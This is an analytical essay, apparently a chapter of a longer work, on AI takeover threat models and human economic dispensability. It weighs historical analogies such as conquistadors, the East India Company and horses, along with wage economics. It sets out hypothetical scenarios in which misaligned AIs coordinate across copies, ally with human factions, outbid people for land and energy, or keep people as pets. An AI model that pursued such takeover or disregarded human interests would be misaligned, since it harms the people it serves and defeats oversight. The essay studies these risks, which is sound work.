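AI's progress through the range of human ability mostly doesn't look like a jump. AI took decades to cross that range in board games. In forecasting, the last part, from ordinary people to the best forecasters, seems to have taken a year or two. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that this had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with the models of 2024. Even so, five years is long enough for people to use several generations of AI and see some of them fail.

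The slow crossing may partly result from how language models learn. By imitating ordinary writing, a model quickly reaches roughly ordinary human ability, but there is far less text by the best people to imitate, and much of their thinking is never written down. Models already learn partly from their own attempts in mathematics and programming. An AI that learned mainly this way might not slow down at that point, just as the Go program that learned only by playing against itself did not.

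It is easier to establish that AI's abilities are uneven than how fast they pass through the human range. Programs passed the best human chess players in 2006 and the best Go players in 2017, and matched professional forecasters in 2026. Even within AI research, the best model did better than experts at choosing experiments, while OpenAI's models reliably completed only short tasks. AI does not reach human level on a single date, and a system that matches an ordinary person at its weakest skill will already be far better than anyone at others.

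The last stage of AI's passage through the range of human ability could be abrupt, because a plan can fail for lack of a single skill. Suppose an AI is already superhuman at programming and persuasion, and its skill at organisation goes from worse than almost anyone's to better than anyone's in two years. Its ability to carry out a plan that needs all three skills would rise just as far in those two years, even if the other two skills took decades to develop.

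## What do past encounters between unequal groups show?

An AI with all the skills needed for a takeover would still have to defeat whoever opposed it, and greater ability often isn't enough to win. People have always lived beside others who are far cleverer, richer or better organised than they are. The cleverest people don't rule the rest or get rid of them, and small countries can survive for centuries next to large ones that could easily conquer them. Some critics of takeover scenarios conclude that being outmatched is normal, and that a very capable AI would be another powerful neighbour.

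Grace (2022) makes the most detailed case for this view in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that millions of people built between Alice's time and his. So an AI with the mind of one clever person, and no access to what others have learned or made, would have roughly Alice's power.

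Intelligence also brings surprisingly little power within a single society. About one person in 44 has an IQ of 130 or more, and Grace cites estimates that such people earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force. Money, allies, reputation and legal rights all help people gain power, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh all of them. An AI might start with none of these. It may be unable to own property, its owners may keep whatever it earns, and people may refuse to trust it.

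She makes a similar point about technology. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to outdo such a project by itself.

This is a good argument about one AI, but it is much weaker when there are many. Chan and colleagues thought OpenAI's computers could run 20 million AI researchers, which would be 200 times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, although building a bomb also takes physical work. Grace accepts that the outcome depends on how much thinking AIs do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. She also expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at working together. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but she can't see how anyone could consider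 catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied that most of Grace's objections either already have answers or disappear if one states the argument for AI risk slightly differently. They think that even if slightly superhuman AIs have to work within society, a more capable one will eventually be able to take over alone.

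### Companies and governments

Grace also compares AI with corporations. She rewrote the usual argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI", and most of it still made sense. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to make those goals match what people want, and a large corporation can do things no individual can. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson likewise calls large organisations "superintelligent". He points out that teams of advertisers and game designers have been able to manipulate individuals for decades. People cope by listening to many competing persuaders and by trusting other teams to advise them, and Hanson thinks they could do the same with AIs.

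The comparison is reassuring only if what restrains companies would also restrain AIs. Grace suggests that companies may be safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be dangerous, and asks that the argument for AI risk include these conditions. They are easy to include. A company that wanted to poison a city would need employees to do it, and any of them could refuse or call the police. It is also limited to ideas that its human employees can think of. A company run entirely by AIs would have neither limitation.

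Employees who know more than their employers can often use that information to benefit themselves. Hanson expects AIs to do this too, but says economists have found no evidence that employers lose more when the gap in intelligence is larger. This is somewhat reassuring, but economists have only been able to study human employees, so their findings are weak evidence about an agent far more capable than its employer.

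*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies to Grace that companies are the wrong comparison because the most powerful human organisations are governments. Their record is much less reassuring. Governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, and a few have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people within days.

Companies have also taken over countries. The economist James Miller includes the British East India Company in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 catalogue of historical parallels to the risks of superintelligence, written with extensive help from AI. The company went to India to trade, then acquired an army, collected taxes and made laws, and ended up ruling much of the subcontinent. A stronger authority, the British government, eventually took over from it in 1858, but Indians had no say in this and remained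 under foreign rule.

### Robots as immigrants or grandchildren

Hanson has long argued that shared laws matter more than shared values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he describes asking his students what sort of robots they would want in future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson thought this was like wanting immigrants to be stupid and sickly in order to look down on them. He argued that someone who had to move abroad would want capable, law-abiding neighbours and would not worry much about how they answered a survey on values.

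Hanson argues that once robots become vastly more capable than people, people will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. They will have little to sell, so they will mainly need a country that respects their savings. He expects robots to respect property if they need the same law themselves, as he also argued in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

In Quillette, Hanson adds that working adults could band together today, kill all the retired people and take their property. He thinks they are held back less by kindness than by fear of punishment, of disapproval and of becoming the victims of the next such seizure. He accepts that violent seizures have happened before and could happen again, with or without AI.

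But workers have other reasons to leave retired people alone. Many have retired parents, and nearly all expect to retire themselves, whereas AIs can't expect to become human. Fear of being the next target of a seizure might restrain AIs more than workers, since better models replace them within months, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that expected its successors to share its goals.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson also compares AIs with future generations. He says that cultures change roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace could increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, two centuries of change would take four years. People would then live alongside more powerful human descendants whose values they might find appalling. Hanson asks why AIs with strange values should be so much more frightening than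 these descendants.

Hanson says that most people who replied to him expected future humans to share more of their values than AIs would, but couldn't explain why. Part of the reason may be that future humans, however strange their beliefs, will need food, clean air and a mild climate, and meeting those needs will tend to keep the Earth habitable for other people. AIs need electricity and chips, and meeting those needs may not have the same effect. Hanson accepts that a single AI that suddenly conquered everything would be less likely to respect the property of older minds than a whole world of descendants would.

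Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have roughly human values from the claim that developers will train them to fit into a human economy. He also doubts that laws would continue to protect people if AIs held most of the military power. He takes the point about descendants more seriously, and is uncomfortable with anyone trying to control the values of the future. But if future humans would have terrible values, that is a reason to worry about them too, and it doesn't make AI any safer.

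A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends another part of Hanson's view. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they never try, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. The same might be true of AIs, and an AI that planned a revolt would risk exposure every time it told another AI. This is a good objection to treating all AIs as one agent, but it is less convincing for a million copies of the same model.

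### The island of Atlantis

In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) compared fears about AI to old fears about admitting too many foreigners or giving young people too much freedom. Kokotajlo replied in *Linkpost*, a forum discussion of the essay, with a story about an imaginary island.

Kokotajlo considers a hypothetical in which European explorers discover Atlantis in 1500. Atlantis is an empire with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs that no army can climb. The Atlanteans let Europeans in as traders, servants and craftsmen, but Atlantean law forbids citizens to learn how European technology works. This ban represents people's inability to keep up with AI. By 1800, Europeans outnumber Atlanteans by 100 to one and run nearly the whole economy. Although the Europeans came in gradually and on terms the Atlanteans set, Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would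 still be in control.

The growth in this story is slow. If there was one European for every hundred Atlanteans at the start, and the Atlantean population stayed constant, the European population would have to grow only about 3% a year. AIs could multiply much faster. If the number of copies doubled every six months, the same ten-thousandfold increase would take less than seven years.

Texas is a rough real-life equivalent. In the 1820s the Mexican government allowed American settlers to move there if they accepted Mexican law. By 1836 the settlers outnumbered the Mexican residents several times over, and they broke away with the help of some of those residents. AIs would be more like these settlers than like most immigrants, who usually arrive from many places in modest numbers and whose children marry into the local population. AIs could arrive in huge numbers from a few sources and would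 never merge with the people already there.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for real conquests by small groups. The best known began in 1519, when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and 13 horses. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage, then had to fight his way out of the city when its people rebelled. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, and captured the city.

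Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. The emperor, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him and had some 40,000 men nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. That was about 240 for every Spaniard. Pizarro's men ambushed and captured Atahualpa, collected a huge ransom in gold and executed him anyway. The Spanish took the Inca capital, Cuzco, in 1533, but did not put down the last of the resistance until 1572.

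The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. He captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, so he never closed the Red Sea to rival traders. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Afonso's success when he says that Afonso had completed his plan by that year.

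Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with only moderately better technology and strategy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have conquered Mexico, and guesses that the Europeans' experience also helped. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this.

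Historians give less credit to the conquerors' abilities. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox contributed as much as arms and strategy to the fall of Tenochtitlán. Disease had also killed the previous Inca emperor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. When readers raised this, Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, replied that Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor before smallpox arrived, that the disease also killed Cortés's allies, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic.

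Local allies were just as important. At most about one in 80 of the people attacking Tenochtitlán was Spanish. Many of the rest came from Tlaxcala, a city at odds with the Aztecs, and must have seen the Spaniards as useful partners in a local war. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them as well.

Some military historians also think the gap in weapons was enormous. Horses, steel and closely drilled infantry were old inventions in Europe and Asia, and a Roman army might have had many of the same advantages in Mexico. If they are right, the conquest is poor evidence that a small military advantage is enough.

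The conquests are better evidence against a different assumption, that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Cortés was far weaker than the Aztecs, but he entered a divided society where a powerful faction wanted his help. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which one human side takes advice from AIs, wins, and finds that its advisers have become the real rulers.

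Miller's catalogue includes a similar case from China. Rebels captured Beijing in 1644, and a general of the defeated Ming dynasty let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight the rebels. The Manchus drove the rebels out, put their own emperor on the throne and ruled China until 1912.

It is easy to find such cases by looking only at successful conquests. Kokotajlo denies that he did this, saying that the conquistadors had few failures. But the conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez failed to conquer Florida. About 300 men marched inland with him in 1528, and four made it back to Spanish territory. Miller agreed with a reader that *Precedents for the Unprecedented* would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. For example, Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army in 1896, and Japan copied Western industry and weapons so quickly that no Western country colonised it.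 People probably couldn't protect themselves from superintelligence as Japan did, because they couldn't learn to think as well as the AI.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and others often compare humans with chimpanzees to argue that a small difference in intelligence can lead to complete dominance. The two species share most of their DNA, and the human brain has the same basic plan as a chimpanzee's but is about three times as large. Yet people decide how much forest chimpanzees have left. Chimpanzees could not have foreseen rifles or logging companies, and an AI as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees might likewise have powers that people can't foresee.

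The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that this is only one case. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but leopards kill them. Grace similarly points out that elephants don't rule gnats. In general, the most intelligent animal in an area doesn't control it. Humans may have crossed some threshold that no other animal has reached, and nobody knows whether there is another above us.

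The threshold may have been the ability to accumulate knowledge. Commenters on the post cite the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the writer David Chapman, who argue that humans became powerful mainly through culture. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old but has farmed for only about 12,000, so for at least 94% of our history, people with brains about the size of ours had no farms, cities or writing. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory. European explorers with modern educations died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers hadn't learned local methods of finding and preparing food. Some isolated groups forgot how to make complex tools, such as boats, once they had too few people to pass on the skill.

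Brains still mattered, because only an animal that is very good at learning from others can build up knowledge in this way. Early humans could already cook and make tools that no chimpanzee could copy. But while a modest biological difference allowed knowledge to build up, most of humans' power came more than a hundred thousand years later.

The Spaniards and the Aztecs both accumulated knowledge, but the difference in what they had accumulated mattered greatly when they met. This counts against one commenter's argument that AI can't do to people what people did to chimpanzees. The commenter reasons that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and people already do, so AI could only accumulate it faster. Another commenter imagines waking up for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few of these days, the sleeper would be hopelessly out of date. People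 might be in that position in a world full of AIs that thought thirty times as fast.

AI also doesn't have to repeat the slow part of human history. Language models start with much of what people have written, and developers can copy what one model learns to others. But AI relies heavily on human culture. A language model built in 1950 would have had no internet to learn from and might have been almost useless. Grace adds that much practical knowledge isn't written down, and people learn it from colleagues or build it into factories. An AI would need access to workplaces to acquire it, and people could refuse that access.

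Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to turn comparisons like these into probabilities. His estimates of the share of other species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears ranged from zero to 67%, depending on which animals he counted and whether he treated humans as typical or as a rare exception. He combined these with evidence from governments, companies, earlier inventions and other sources, and got average estimates of 0.03% to 4% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, and 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control.

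He offers these as rough starting points, and control of resources isn't the same as a takeover, since people might be happy for AI to manage some of them. The numbers still show how much depends on the choice of comparison. Most of his comparisons do not make extinction more likely than not, and the most worrying one is the human effect on other animals.

### Which features are new?

The table compares AI with several of these cases. "Common law" means rules that the weaker side can enforce against the stronger.

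| | Gifted people and everyone else | Companies and individuals | Spaniards and Aztecs | Humans and chimpanzees | Advanced AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | Modest in most of life | Large in resources, small in intelligence | Large in weapons, little or none in intelligence | Very large | Uneven now, possibly very large later |
| Speed of its growth | Slow | Years to decades | Grew over millennia, then met suddenly | Many thousands of years | Possibly months |
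| Ability to copy oneself | No | Slowly, by hiring | No | No, only by having children | Yes, in minutes if there are enough chips |
| Mutual dependence | Strong | Strong | The Spaniards needed allies and labour | Humans don't need chimpanzees | Strong now, but could end |
| Shared biology and interests | Yes | Companies consist of people | Shared biology, conflicting interests | Similar biology, few shared interests | No shared biology, interests uncertain |
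| Common law | Yes | Usually | No | No | For the owners, and for AIs only while people can enforce it |

Most of these features have appeared before. The Aztecs faced invaders with far better weapons, and chimpanzees live alongside humans, who don't need them. Rapid multiplication is also an old danger. Miller mentions the rabbits in Australia, where a small number released in 1859 had hundreds of millions of descendants within a human lifetime. They did great damage to native plants and animals without being superintelligent.

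But none of the real cases combines all the features that AI might have. AIs could work throughout human society, as companies do, while multiplying even faster than rabbits and improving within months. They would also share no bodily needs with people. Kokotajlo invented Atlantis because no real country has been in quite this position, and even the newcomers in Atlantis were human.

The critics are right that people have long been outmatched by others, often without harm, and that greater ability doesn't automatically lead to a takeover. But the weaker people in their examples had protections that could fail against AI. Citizens can vote out a government only if those in power accept the result, and a strike works only if the employer needs the workers. Where the weaker side had no such protection, as in Mexico, the results were often terrible.

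People also have an important advantage that the Aztecs lacked, because they are building the AIs. A participant in the Atlantis discussion made this point about horses, which didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society as servants. Developers can test an AI thousands of times before they release it, retrain it, or decide not to build a stronger one. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a huge advantage, but only if people use it to give AIs the right goals or to limit what they can do. This will be easiest while AIs still need people to make their chips and keep the electricity on.

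## Would people be dispensable if AI did everything better?

AIs may not always need people's help. If they could do everything better, including making chips and running power stations, people might seem dispensable. That could mean that nobody would pay for human work, that those in power, whether human or AI, would have no reason to look after people, or that people would matter less morally because they could do less. The third would not follow from the first two, since killing a retired miner is just as wrong even if he earns nothing and has no influence.

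### Trading with something that is better at everything

The usual reason for optimism about human work is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can make one design or four meals.

| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | What one meal costs in lost designs |
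|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | ¼ |

If one meal trades for half a design, the person can cook four meals and exchange them for two designs, twice as many as they could have made themselves. The AI's owner gets four meals for two designs, whereas the AI would have had to give up four designs to cook them. Both sides gain, even though the AI is 25 times better at cooking and 100 times better at designing.

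Now suppose that the land and energy that sustain the person for an hour could instead run another copy of the AI for an hour. Whoever owns those resources can support the person and gain two designs from the trade, or run the copy and get 100. Even if the person worked for nothing, the four meals would free the AI to make only four more designs. Comparative advantage shows how two parties should divide the work once both exist, but not that keeping both is the best use of resources or that the weaker one will earn enough to live on.

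The economist Noah Smith accepts this condition in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he reposted in 2026, adding a note that it was not a promise. He thinks people could keep well-paid jobs if something limits AI without limiting people. The supply of chips might be such a limit, since people don't need chips to live. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If chips are the limit, the owner in the example can't turn the person's food into another AI, so the trade is still worthwhile. But if energy or land is the limit, AI companies could bid up the price until people can't afford food. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy or land.

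### A ceiling on wages

Smith also argues that this protection would survive any increase in the number of chips, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why it might not. If AIs did all the designing and people did all the cooking, more chips would mean more designs but no more meals. Meals would become so expensive that it would be profitable to have some AIs cook. Restrepo expects AIs to eventually do every kind of work that growth depends on, though people might do some of it alongside them. Some of the remaining work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, may stay exclusively human.

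Once AIs cook too, a meal is worth one design, because an AI gives up one design to make it. The four meals the person cooks in an hour are then worth four designs, twice as much as before. But the wage can't rise any further relative to the price of computing, however much the economy grows, because above that level employers would use an AI instead. If the person's living costs equal the cost of running an AI, they come to 100 designs an hour.

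Restrepo is more optimistic than this example suggests. He shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. But the people in that zone would also need land and fuel, and have to compete with AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges this gap, and adds that AI would help expand the supply of both.

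Even if wages hold up, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. All the world's computers perform about 10^21 by the estimates he cites, so together they would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Yet Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone could run 20 million AI researchers. If that estimate is roughly right, doing a person's work takes far less computation than a brain seems to perform, and the ceiling on wages is lower than the brain estimates imply.

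Wages could fall suddenly even if AI improves gradually. If chips are scarce, AIs take over a worker's tasks one at a time and wages adjust smoothly. But if chips are plentiful and only the right method is missing, firms can automate a task as soon as someone finds the method. When firms automate the last task a worker can do this way, the worker's wage in Restrepo's model drops at once to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

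### When wages don't cover food

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett examined what happens when some resources can't grow. Economists often assume that output depends on technology, labour, capital and land in a formula like this one, which has invented exponents:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

A worker's wage is the extra output from adding one more worker. If AIs that can replace people in every job multiply the labour force by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If factories and machines also multiply by 100, the wage falls by only 37%, and technology that is 58% more productive would return it to its original level.

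Barnett thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because workers starved and the survivors became harder to replace. If AIs can do all the work, the lower limit on wages is the cost of running an AI, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

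He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125. These numbers don't come from the formula, and they are only as good as his judgement about how quickly innovation and the supply of AIs will grow. But the outcome is not unusual. A comment on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, though every one of them has a comparative advantage in something.

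Physical work may last longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to reflect that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take enormous amounts of computing. If robots need enough computing, people could keep some essential jobs for a long time, along with a lasting share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests people may also keep the work of checking AI's output and handling situations that nobody has data on, but it describes the human advantage in those situations as strictly provisional.

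### Horses

Horses at first benefited from machines, because railways needed them to take goods to and from stations. But the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, even though horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that cheap food didn't save them, because the land for stables and the labour of caring for horses had become more valuable for other purposes.

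Maxwell Tabarrok, in *What about the horses*, gives three reasons why people are in a better position than horses were. He argues that engines outperformed horses by about the same factor at every task, while AI's advantage over people varies from task to task, so people and AIs can specialise. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology to produce more, which is why farmers still earn a living although food is cheap. Finally, people own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

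Several readers weren't persuaded by his point about specialising. One noted that drivers will choose an engine over a horse whether they want speed or pulling power, even if the engine's advantage is larger in one than in the other. This is right if engines are cheap and plentiful, but a driver who can't get one may still settle for a horse. The important difference between people and AI may therefore be how fast the supply of each can grow. Another reader estimated that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker, and 20 minutes to start a new AI worker.

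Someone else compared the energy use of people and AI. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so if a better worker ran on 10 watts, one person's energy could power ten of them. Today's AI is far from that efficient, since a single H100 chip can draw 700 watts, though one chip can serve many users at once. A person also needs far more than 100 watts once you count farming, heating and transport.

Tabarrok says he would worry about robots that are both fairly expensive and roughly as intelligent as humans. They would replace many workers without making society much richer, so there would be little new spending to create other jobs.

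The comparison with horses is good evidence that a useful worker can become uneconomic, but weaker evidence about what happens next. Owners decided how many horses to breed, whereas people can vote, save money and object. Even if people's work lost its value as completely as horses' work did, their numbers would not have to fall. The outcome would depend on who controlled the wealth and whether they had any reason to share it.

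### Why would the powerful look after people?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies would lose most of their reasons to look after people. At present, a government that builds good schools gets more productive taxpayers, and a company that pays well attracts better staff. People can also threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting, striking or rebelling. If AIs do the work and robots do the fighting, governments and companies gain less from looking after people and run less risk by neglecting them.

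The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who can get money out of the ground has less need for educated citizens. Drago and Laine cite a study by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had autocratic rulers from the 1970s and earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, the death rate among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

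So the money does not determine what happens to people. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's largely to fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. They have more hope for democracies. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. A study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strong democracies did not.

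They answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that wanting a teacher is not enough if nobody has a reason to fund the school. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

The argument probably understates how much governments already support people who bring in no money. Pensions and health care for the old are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, though retired people and their children can vote. Supporting everyone would also become cheaper relative to the economy as it grew. If output per person rose tenfold, a 10% tax would be enough to give everybody today's average income. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund this would fall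 behind its rivals, but 10% is less than many countries now spend on pensions alone.

Their greatest worry is a government that needs nothing from its people. This has no precedent, because even oil states have needed human soldiers and officials. Nobody knows how long voters would keep their influence over such a government. If they lost it while people still controlled the AIs, a few people would rule, which would not be an AI takeover. But misaligned AIs in power would have no more use for taxpayers than a human dictator in the same position, and they would have no children or neighbours among the people they ruled.

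### Could people live off what they own?

People could perhaps stop working and live on the profits of AI if they owned enough capital, but most own very little. The poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. Drago and Laine agree that owners would do well, since they could buy superhuman labour directly instead of having to find and persuade talented people. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that people could lose out even if they stayed employed, with lower pay and most of the gains going to owners of capital.

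Even the owners might lose their position over time. European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and political power, but within two centuries newer fortunes had overtaken theirs, often without violence. Most of the growth was in factories and railways that the landowners didn't own. If AIs could own property, something similar might happen to everyone. Suppose AIs begin with 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 30% a year. People have living expenses, so their wealth grows by only 20%. After about 57 years the AIs own half. People would by then be more than 30,000 times richer than at the start, so a shrinking share wouldn't necessarily make them poor. But AIs might be able to outbid them for land and energy, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

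AIs can't own property now, and people could keep it that way. But ownership brings less control than it seems to, because shareholders rarely understand a company as well as its managers do. If AIs ran every company, human owners would depend on them for information about what they owned.

Those who trust legal rights to protect people point out that billionaires hire workers instead of robbing them, and that strong countries mostly trade with weak ones. Fighting wastes resources, and, as Hanson argues, AIs may themselves need the same property laws that protect people. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defends giving AIs legal freedoms of their own, partly because this could make their relations with people safer. Those freedoms would give an AI more to gain from cooperating, which, in the model of an attempted coup, delays or prevents the attempt.

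The usual reply is that a right is worth only as much as its enforcement. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that arguments about trade stop being relevant once one side can use force. If AIs also ran the courts and the police, people's savings might be protected only by the difficulty AIs would have in agreeing to take them. Agreement would be easy if most of the AIs were copies of a few models. Legal rights therefore seem most useful early on, when AIs would still have much to lose by violating them, and they are a poor substitute for AIs whose goals include people doing well.

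### Workers, trading partners and pets

In "Will AI find us useful to keep around?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't expect misaligned AIs to want to keep happy, free people around, because doing so is hardly ever the most efficient way to achieve anything. A person and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone, and doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect a superintelligence to value human advice for its variety, as some people hope, because it could design AI minds that are more varied than people and need fewer resources to run.

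They reject the hope of trade for the same reason. An AI would buy something from people only if it wanted it and couldn't get it more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky illustrates this with sunlight. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would lose very little by sparing that light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, and won't pay that much for a biscuit he could buy for less in any shop.

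An AI that wanted company or amusement might keep people as pets, but it could also make something that suited it better. People did roughly this when they bred wolves into dogs, some of which have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. If AIs bred people for their charm, that would be a takeover even if nobody went hungry.

These arguments give strong reason to doubt that people would be useful to a superintelligence, but weaker reason to doubt that it would leave them alone, because few agents get rid of everything that isn't the best possible means to an end. Cities keep old churches on land that could hold offices. Magnus Carlsen still makes a living from chess, although any laptop can beat him, because spectators would rather watch people. But Carlsen depends on an audience with money to spend, and the churches survive because somebody likes them.

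If an AI would give up so little by sparing the Earth, a tiny amount of concern for people might be enough. According to *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs are unlikely to have even that much. This is the least certain step in the argument, since developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for being helpful, and some concern for people could survive even if the rest of the training failed. Slight concern could also lead to outcomes people wouldn't want, such as an AI preserving a few thousand of them in a reserve. Economics can't settle whether AIs would have any concern for people, because that is a question about alignment.

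Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that can already do everything, including building and repairing its own machines. Until an AI can do that, it would have to keep people around, whatever its goals. This period could last decades, or only a few years if AIs get good at robotics quickly.

### Does ability determine what people are owed?

People have long used claims about ability to justify ruling others. Thomas Jefferson did so himself, but he also wrote the best-known reply. He had written that he suspected Black people of being inferior in reason, and Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who opposed slavery, sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers. In his answer of February 1809, Jefferson said he hoped to see his doubts refuted, but that whatever people's degree of talent, "it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make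 him the master of other people or their property.

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people are owed equal justice because they can form a plan for their own lives and have a sense of justice. Some people have these capacities to a greater degree than others, but anyone who has them to a sufficient degree counts fully. He compared this to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than one near the edge. On this view, a superintelligence might have these capacities to a much greater degree than any person, but people would still count fully.

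An AI might ask why the standard for who is owed justice should be one that people happen to meet. Rawls could answer that the standard is the ability to treat others justly, which people don't lose when something smarter appears. He had more trouble with babies and people with severe mental disabilities. He included babies by counting the potential for this ability, but left the hardest cases open.

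In the same book, Rawls followed David Hume in thinking that questions of justice arise among those with roughly similar powers, none of whom can dominate all the others. Hume had imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak ever to resist them or make them regret an injury. He thought people should treat such creatures gently but would not strictly owe them justice, and would not let them own property. People would be in the same position under a superintelligence. Anyone who finds Hume's conclusion unacceptable has a reason to base rights on something other than a balance of power.

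Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) argues that the same amount of suffering matters equally whoever feels it, so intelligence is no more relevant than sex or skin colour. On this view, people would keep their claim not to suffer however far AI surpassed them. But Singer is a utilitarian, and utilitarians add up everyone's interests. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that this would entitle a "utility monster", which enjoyed resources far more than anyone else did, to all of them. If AIs can have experiences at all, one with intense enough experiences could be such a monster, though greater intelligence alone wouldn't make it one.

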